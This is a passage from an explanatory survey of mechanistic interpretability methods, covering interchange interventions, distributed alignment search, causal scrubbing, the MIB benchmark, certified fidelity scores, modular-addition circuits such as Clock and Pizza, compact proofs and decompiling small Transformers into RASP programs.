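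Copying the contents of a location that holds $a$ and $b$ separately has the same effect on the output as copying those of one that holds their sum $a+b$, so no choice of inputs can distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look within the location for a smaller part that holds $a$ alone.

### The same sum in GPT-2

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this kind of test on a version of GPT-2 Small they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, they looked for a part that held one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three.

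The model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only their full sum at layer 11. In the layers between, no single hypothesis about a partial sum fitted well. The best-fitting hypothesis was that the model adds the first two numbers first, which makes sense because it has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that these intermediate layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combining several algorithms, each for some of the inputs.

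The hypothesis that a layer held the full sum had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% at every layer, including early ones where the model hadn't added anything. The researchers had searched the residual stream at all token positions together, so the part they swapped could carry all three numbers, which determine the answer whether or not the model has added them yet. They call this hypothesis trivial because it has no intermediate step that could be wrong. IIA is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how specific the proposed algorithm is about intermediate steps. The researchers count the inputs for which the explanation includes a real intermediate step, and they found a tradeoff between this count and accuracy.

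### Distributed alignment search

Early work on causal abstraction assumed that each variable sits in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong even in a network with two neurons. The network takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and determines whether both are 1. Its neurons compute

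$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. It is natural to guess that $h_1$ holds $p$ and $h_2$ holds $q$. To test this, take a base with $p=0$ and $q=1$ and a source where both are 1. Copying $p$ from the source makes both inputs 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". But copying $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false".

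The network does hold $p$ and $q$ separately, but along directions rotated by 20 degrees from its neurons. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps one coordinate and then reverses that rotation, every swap gives the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically:

1. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and token, and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
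2. Start with that many random perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Swap only the part of the activation that lies along these directions: $h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $R$ to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA.

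Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS found directions for the two checks that gave an IIA of 100%, while the best groups of neurons reached 73%. The researchers then looked for the identity of the first object in a smaller part of the first check's directions. They did no better than chance, which suggests that the network keeps only whether the objects match.

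The language model BERT gave a different result. The researchers had fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence implies another, using pairs that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other reached an IIA of 100%. But a second search, within that variable's directions, found a part that held the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 97–98%. The model was storing both words there and had not yet compared them, so the first search alone would have placed the comparison too early.

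### Alpaca and the price range

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly:

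| Algorithm | Variables tested | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then do the rest | whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Check both limits, then combine | whether the price is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper | 86% | about 50% |
| Compare the price with the middle of the range | the midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
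| Pass on the whole range, then compare | the two limits together | 72% | about 60% |

For example, suppose the base prompt has a range of $3 to $7 and a price of $2, while the source has a range of $1 to $5 and a price of $9. The correct answer to both is "no". If the researcher copies only the result of the lower-limit check from the source, the base price counts as within both limits, so the model should output "yes" if it runs the proposed algorithm. Copying a part of the model that held only the final answer could not produce a "yes", because the answer is "no" in both runs.

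The algorithm that checks only the lower limit specifies less than the one that checks both, and the two are compatible, so its 90% score doesn't make it a better explanation. Both scores are above Alpaca's own accuracy, which is possible because a swap sometimes moves the model into a state where it answers correctly.

The alignment also generalized to new prompts. Directions learned for the lower-limit check with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 to $5.51. Directions for both checks reached 83% when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With "True" and "False", the scores dropped mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the model seems to turn the result into the required word.

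These checks matter because DAS has a lot of freedom in choosing directions. The matrix of directions for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries. When Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a randomly initialised model that couldn't do the task, they found directions with an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would score only slightly less, 66%, but the random model didn't normally answer "yes" or "no", so the directions did affect its output. On the new prompts, the directions from the random model scored 0%.

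A low score is weaker evidence against an algorithm than a high score is for it. The model might represent the variable nonlinearly, or somewhere nobody searched. In Alpaca, the researchers searched seven of the 32 layers. The low scores therefore make the midpoint and whole-range algorithms less likely but do not rule them out.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the output changes in the way the algorithm predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test of whether the model's performance stays the same when the hypothesis implies it should.

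For the three-number sum, the hypothesis might be that one location holds $a+b$ and another holds $c$. To test this on the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher replaces the first location's activation with its activation on (3, 0, 8), which has the same $a+b$, and the second location's activation with its activation on (7, 7, 3), which has the same $c$. The rest of the network gets its activations from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. If another part of the network also carries information that the answer depends on, that information now comes from the wrong input, and the output will usually be wrong.

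In a deeper network, causal scrubbing works backwards from the output. For each part in the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives the variable assigned to that part the same value, then repeats this for the parts that feed into it. Interchange interventions typically swap one variable and leave the rest of the network on the base input. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows at the same time, so it also tests whether the hypothesis has left something out.

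The result is a single percentage for the whole hypothesis, where 100% means that the scrubbed model performs as well as the original and 0% means that it performs as badly as if the right answers were shuffled. Redwood tested an explanation of a small Transformer that determines whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to this explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance when it included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included details of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both.

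The most detailed hypothesis scored lowest because each added detail allows more replacements, up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Scrubbing scores are therefore hard to compare unless the hypotheses are equally specific. One of the researchers later commented on the post that they had thought they knew how to interpret the numbers but were "pretty confused".

A high score can also be misleading. If a hypothesis about indirect object identification left out the heads that make the right answer less likely, scrubbing would remove their influence. This could improve performance and make an incomplete explanation look complete. Scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every sequence with more than ten tokens contained a comma, and no shorter sequence did, a hypothesis about length and one about commas would allow the same replacements.

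### Comparing methods: the MIB benchmark

Researchers had mostly evaluated their methods on different tasks with different measures, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB to provide common tests. One of its two tracks tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find the variables of a given algorithm in a model.

The circuit track measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, so that a method's score doesn't depend on a lucky choice of size. One score measures how well a circuit does the task, and the other measures how closely it matches the whole model's behavior, including its tendencies towards the wrong answer. Refined forms of attribution patching, which approximate the effect of patching each connection, did best overall. Exact patching did not always beat them. This may be because it is so slow that the researchers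 ran it on fewer examples, or because the effect of removing connections one at a time doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

In the variable track, the researcher receives an algorithm and must find the part of the model that holds one of its variables. For addition, one variable is whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying this variable from the source to the base removes the carry, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

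For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is the fourth, "D", in the base prompt and the second, "Q", in the source prompt, where the letters are P, Q, R and S. Copying the position from the source to the base should make the model answer "B", while copying the letter should make it answer "Q".

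Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which part of a vector to swap. DAS learns new directions. Three other methods start with fixed units and learn which of them to include. These units are the vector's plain dimensions, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest method swaps the whole vector. The table shows the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

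| Method | Position of the right option, simple questions (Gemma-2 2B) | Position of the right option, science questions (Llama-3.1 8B) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2 2B) | Carry in addition (Llama-3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Plain dimensions | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
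| Sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that can create new directions to fit the algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features and plain dimensions are both fixed units, selected using the same training signal, and the features generally did no better and often did worse. These autoencoders therefore offer little to someone who already knows which variable to look for. They may still help a researcher who doesn't yet have a hypothesis, but MIB doesn't test that.

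The benchmark calls the plain dimensions "neurons", but most of them are coordinates of the residual stream. The result therefore has little bearing on the dispute over whether MLP neurons have clear meanings.

None of the five methods found convincing evidence of a carry variable. The results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and those for Llama-3.1 were only slightly encouraging. These models may add numbers without carrying, or they may represent the carry in a way that these methods can't isolate.

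### How many swaps are enough

IIA is an average over a sample of swaps, so it has a margin of error, which papers often leave out. For a number of swaps $n$ fixed in advance, the true score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, a measured score of 90% from 100 swaps is compatible with a true score anywhere from 76% to 100%. Guaranteeing a margin of two percentage points takes about 4,600 swaps.

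The formula doesn't apply if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. In one version, for each possible true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the outcome of every swap, at odds that are fair if that score is correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the researcher can rule out the score if the gambler gets there. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than a more conservative method that also allows repeated checking.

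Researchers may also want to test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this by giving those swaps less weight in the average, so the result still estimates the score for the original mix of swaps. A researcher who tests many layers and reports only the best tends to overstate that layer's score. One remedy is to require stronger evidence in proportion to the number of layers tested.

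A score such as "99% faithful" has no clear meaning unless the researcher also states which swaps it covers. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping only 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether the simplified network still matched the original after swaps. When each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 swaps were enough to certify a score of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

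Even a certified score does not establish which algorithm the model runs. Asiaee certified that three name mover heads alone restore at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name after activation patching. Those heads write the answer, so they would score highly whichever algorithm the earlier heads used to find it.

### What a high score leaves untested

A high IIA is evidence only about inputs like those tested. In the Alpaca study, the two limits were always between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because the model made errors outside that range. MIB excludes every example that the model gets wrong, so its scores provide no evidence about how errors arise. Wu and colleagues separately tested prompts that Alpaca got wrong and found an IIA of 71%. This suggests that the model often uses the same checks when it fails, but the algorithm always gives the correct answer, so it cannot explain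 the failures.

The swaps also test only some of the possible interventions. They insert activations that the model produces on ordinary inputs, so they don't test how it behaves if an unusual prompt or an attack pushes a variable outside its usual range. The formal definition requires the prediction to hold even when several variables change at once, each to a value from a different source. The Alpaca experiments used one source at a time, so they left many of these combinations untested.

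IIA tests how later parts of the model use a variable and which value the variable has for each input, but not how the model computes that value. In MIB's algorithm for multiple-choice questions, the position of the right option comes from a lookup table that lists it for every question. For a science question, most of the difficulty is in working out which option is right, and a model could score 100% on this algorithm no matter how it works that out. To explain that step, a researcher would have to add more variables to the algorithm and test each one.

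Even a perfect score does not rule out other algorithms. A flexible enough alignment can fit any algorithm, and intervening on a learned subspace can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

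## A complete worked case: addition modulo 113

The best-known Transformer whose algorithm researchers have reverse-engineered only adds two whole numbers modulo 113, which means taking the ordinary sum and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained this network and worked out its algorithm from the weights.

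The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input is three tokens, *a*, *b* and "=", and it gives its answer at the last position. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but failed on most of the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump **grokking**. Memorised answers would not help with unseen pairs, so by the end the network must be using a general method.

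### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 113 works like moving around a clock face with the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around it. Adding *b* to *a* means starting at *a* and moving *b* places clockwise, and moving from 112 to 0 subtracts 113.

The network represents a position on the circle by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It does this for several circles at once, each with its own frequency $k$. On a circle with frequency $k$, counting up by one moves the point $k/113$ of a full turn. With $w = 2\pi k/113$, the algorithm is:

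1. Convert *a* and *b* into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$ for a few frequencies.
2. Combine them to get the position of the sum:
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$
3. Compare the sum with every candidate answer *c*:
$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$
4. Add up the results for all frequencies and output the *c* with the highest total.

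With frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140° and 30 is at 258°. The angles add up to 398°, which is the same as 38°, the angle for 17. The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so 17 gets the highest score.

One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but some wrong answers come very close. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 30, with every frequency weighted equally, some of the scores are:

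| Candidate *c* | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 alone can hardly distinguish 17 from 25, but frequency 35 separates them easily.

### Which part does each step

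The embedding matrix, the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, carries out step 1. The attention heads and the MLP carry out step 2. The matrices that turn neuron activations into logits carry out steps 3 and 4. For a given candidate $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers, so they can be stored as weights.

Step 2 is the hardest because it multiplies a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, and most operations in a Transformer only add. An attention head can multiply because it scales what it copies by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the attention weight and the copied information are waves of the same frequency, so their product contains terms such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns that cancel out, and together they only make the embeddings larger.

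### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the weights were periodic. They broke the embedding matrix down into sine and cosine waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a significant size. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

Then they tested the formulas. The matrix from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neuron activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of waves at a single frequency and their products explained at least 85% of the neuron's variance.

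The researchers also ran ablations to test whether the network relies on the waves, since a good fit alone doesn't show this. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing.

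The network performs better without the parts that the explanation leaves out, so these parts seem to be mostly noise. The formula is therefore a cleaned-up version of the network rather than an exact copy. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Watching the algorithm form

After finding the key frequencies in the final network, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for them in earlier versions. **Restricted loss** is the loss with only the key frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls as the general method improves. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

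For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, so the general method was forming long before it showed in the network's answers. Between 9,400 and 14,000, test loss suddenly dropped as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed most of what the network had memorised.

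According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking. But these measures require knowing the finished algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### What periodic neurons leave open

The two heads that multiply do so at frequencies 35 and 52. The products at the other three frequencies must therefore come mostly from the MLP. But each MLP neuron only sums its inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contain the right products, but not how the neurons produce them.

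Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier explanations treated the MLP as a black box, even though researchers knew its neurons were periodic. Knowing the frequency of each of the 512 neurons is not enough to tell how the MLP combines the waves.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some had normal attention. Others had constant attention, which always gives every position the same weight, so their heads could not multiply. The researchers concluded that the networks with normal attention used the method above, which they named the **Clock**, and that those with constant attention used a second method, the **Pizza**.

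The Pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 7 + 11 all give 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and these lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on, and it can do that with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons.

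The weakness of this method is that if *a* and *b* are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The pairs 3 + 9 and 12 + 6 have different sums but the same midpoint. As a result, the Pizza score for each candidate has an extra factor that shrinks towards zero for such pairs:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

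Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. In a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The accuracy of a network with normal attention did not depend on $a-b$. With three circles, the constant-attention network got 91% of sums right and the normal-attention network got 100%.

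Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and normal. As attention increased, the learned algorithm changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before the change occurred. Some networks may mix the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings, and the researchers left the others largely unexplained.

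Yip and colleagues then worked out what the neurons in the Pizza networks do. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own offset, or phase $\phi$, and affects the logits through a wave with phase $2\phi$. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

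Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. This explains how neurons that can't multiply turn the half-angle of the midpoint into the full angle of the sum. The explanation also depends on how each neuron's input phase relates to its output phase, which a description of when the neuron fires would leave out.

### Telling the two apart

The logits alone can be misleading. When Yip and colleagues looked at the complete logits of a Pizza network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%. Most neurons had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. These waves helped most when *a* and *b* were nearly opposite, which hid the weakness that identifies the Pizza method.

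A good fit to one formula is weak evidence that a network uses it, because the two formulas are similar. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) created artificial examples of each and found that components from either formula explained 81% of the variance in the other. A better test is to measure how much more variance one set of components explains when added to the other. Adding the Pizza components raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for an artificial Pizza network, but by at most 0.12 points for networks trained to add modulo 31, so the trained networks look like Clocks.

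### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

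Because 113 is prime, it can't be split up this way, but each frequency still gives higher scores to a particular set of candidates. For 100 + 30, frequency 14 gives its highest scores to 17 and then to 9, 25, 1 and 33, which are 8 or 16 away from 17. Frequency 35 gives its highest scores to 17, 59, 88, 46 and 101. When the scores are added up, 17 has the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call these sets "approximate cosets", and their algorithm the **approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem**.

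They proved that a network can clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about this rate. Networks that added modulo 66 also tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the sets of candidates are exact.

These results support the theory, but the claim that all the networks share an algorithm is weaker than it sounds. The proof that neurons fire on approximate cosets assumes that they follow waves, and any neuron that follows a wave will fire on an approximate coset. The abstract algorithm therefore adds little to the fact that the neurons are periodic, and it does not specify how the neurons combine *a* and *b*.

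Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division into Clock and Pizza in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the neurons in hundreds of one-layer networks by frequency and looked at the neurons' inputs before the nonlinear function. With both normal and constant attention, these inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza method predicts. The same was true of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

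If they are right, most of the multiplication happens in the MLP even when attention could do it. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' neuron formulas, which describe activations after the nonlinear function, when products have already appeared. But it doesn't explain away the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs, since two networks can start with the same representation and process it differently.

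Whether the networks run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Level of description | Do the two kinds of network match? |
|---|---|
| The answers | yes |
| Several frequencies each favour some candidates, and the highest total wins | yes |
| What enters the first layer's neurons | almost exactly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| How the logits depend on $a-b$ | no, according to Zhong and colleagues |
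| Which frequencies the network uses | no, and they also differ between training runs of the same kind of network |

McCracken and colleagues make a similar point about breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a queue or a linked list. The right level of description depends on what someone wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums will fail if the network loses a circle requires knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza.

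Researchers have had the same disagreement about related tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) treats the trigonometric method as a special case of an algorithm for any group, a mathematical structure with one operation for combining its elements. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated that paper's setup for permutations and reached a different conclusion. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the approach to modular multiplication. Large language models may not work this way even on similar problems. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B adds hours or months as ordinary base-10 numbers and then converts the result.

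### Compact proofs

Comparing rival explanations of the same network requires a common measure. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using an explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should yield a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

Running a small network on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but the calculation is very long. A proof that uses an explanation of how the network works can skip most of the cases. The proof must assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out, so an explanation that is wrong about something important gives only a weak guarantee of accuracy. This makes the test stricter than mean or resample ablation.

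Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small Transformers with a single attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the tradeoff:

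| What the proof uses | Calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing: it checks all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| the separate paths through the network, which make it enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95% |
| also the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | about 2 million | 70% |

For proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the explanation matched the network better. The drop from 95% to 70% partly measures what the explanation misses. Attention in these networks depends almost entirely on a number's size, and the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of anything else that influences it.

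Small errors like this are the main obstacle. A proof that simplifies several matrices the network multiplies together must assume that their errors reinforce each other as much as possible. In practice they mostly don't, but unless the proof includes a reason why, its guarantee can fall to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists.

Yip and colleagues applied the method to the integral in their Pizza networks. In the network they studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. A proof short enough to avoid checking every input could only guarantee an error below 48% to 70%. The explanation lets them skip cases, but they don't fully understand why the approximation is so good.

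Compact proofs can also reveal when an explanation fails. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to test a new explanation of networks trained on groups, which combined the two earlier accounts. It obtained good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Where the proof failed, many of the networks turned out to work differently from how the explanation described.

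Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the key bottleneck for larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove a more modest claim, that an attention mechanism found on one input persists when that input is slightly altered. Even then, its bounds for the first layer of GPT-2 were loose by about 30 percentage points.

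## Recovering readable programs from trained weights

Researchers worked out the Clock and Pizza algorithms by hand. A circuit found on one sentence template often fails on another. A more ambitious goal is to turn a model's weights into a program that matches the model on every input. Some researchers translate the weights of small models directly into code. Others train models with so few connections that people can read them, or split an ordinary model's weights into parts that it uses separately.

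### Decompiling a Transformer

Huang and colleagues built a decompiler that turns small GPT-2-style Transformers into programs in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP. It first rewrites the whole model as a program without simplifying anything.

Before the first layer, the residual vector at position $i$ is $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$. Here $t_i$ and $p_i$ are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the model's embedding matrices. If $M$ combines a head's query and key matrices, its attention score splits into four terms:

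$$x_i^\top M x_j = t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\, p_j$$

Each term becomes a `select` line. The first term compares two tokens, the middle two compare a token with a position, and the last compares two positions. The matrix $E^\top M E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The head's output splits into a part that carries tokens and a part that carries positions, and these become new variables for later layers. MLPs become elementwise operations, and `project` lines convert the variables into logits.

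The translation is exact only if layer normalisation is linear. Normally it divides each vector by that vector's standard deviation, which varies with the input. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant and check that the model still behaves the same way.

The rewritten program is usually far too long to read. With four heads per layer, the heads' copies multiply the number of variables by five and the MLP doubles the result, so each layer multiplies the number by ten. Four layers therefore turn the two starting variables into 20,000. Since `select` lines compare variables in pairs, a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

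The decompiler then simplifies the program:

1. It gives each connection a trainable gate. A closed gate replaces whatever the connection carries with a constant. Training favours closed gates but penalises changes in the model's output. The decompiler starts with connections between whole components, so it never has to write out the full program, and then prunes individual paths and attention terms.
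2. It tries to replace each remaining operation with a simple primitive from a library, such as "select the positions where the key equals the query".
3. It compares the program with the model on random inputs. Decompilation succeeds if, on at least 90% of inputs, the two make the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

The 16 million lines shrink to three, which count the characters and output the most common one. A one-layer model for the same task starts with 56 lines, which shrink to a program equivalent to the three-line one.

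The test compares the program's outputs with the model's, not with the right answers, so a good program must also reproduce the model's mistakes. The 90% threshold is a judgment call. On average, the programs matched their models on 95% of inputs.

### A recovered program

One of the models learned strings of brackets nested at most four deep, with `a` for an opening bracket and `b` for a closing one. At each position it has to give every symbol that could come next. The decompiler produced this program:

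```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so each position averages evenly over all tokens so far, including a marker at the start of every string, which gives the share of each symbol. The second line turns these shares into a score for each symbol, the third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth allows every symbol with a positive score.

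| String so far | Share of start marker | Share of `a` | Share of `b` | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | `a`, `b` |
| `ab` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | `a`, end |
| `aab` | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | `a`, `b` |
| `aaaa` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | `b` |

The rule depends on how many brackets are open, but an average gives only each symbol's share of the tokens. The start marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the other shares with its share recovers the count. After `aab`, the share of `a` exceeds that of `b` by 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so one bracket is open. Huang and colleagues explain that the string may end only when `a` and `b` are balanced. Another `a` is allowed as long as the difference between their shares is less than four times the marker's share.

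The second line is the least satisfying part because it is still a small neural network, and the researchers inferred its rule from its behaviour on 11 sample inputs. Across their published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations but only 19% of MLP operations. A short program can therefore contain much of the algorithm in one line that is still hard to interpret. The modular addition networks would probably also decompile into a few lines, with the trigonometry hidden in an elementwise operation.

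### Which models decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that still worked on the longer inputs. For the best model on each task, the results were:

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
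| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

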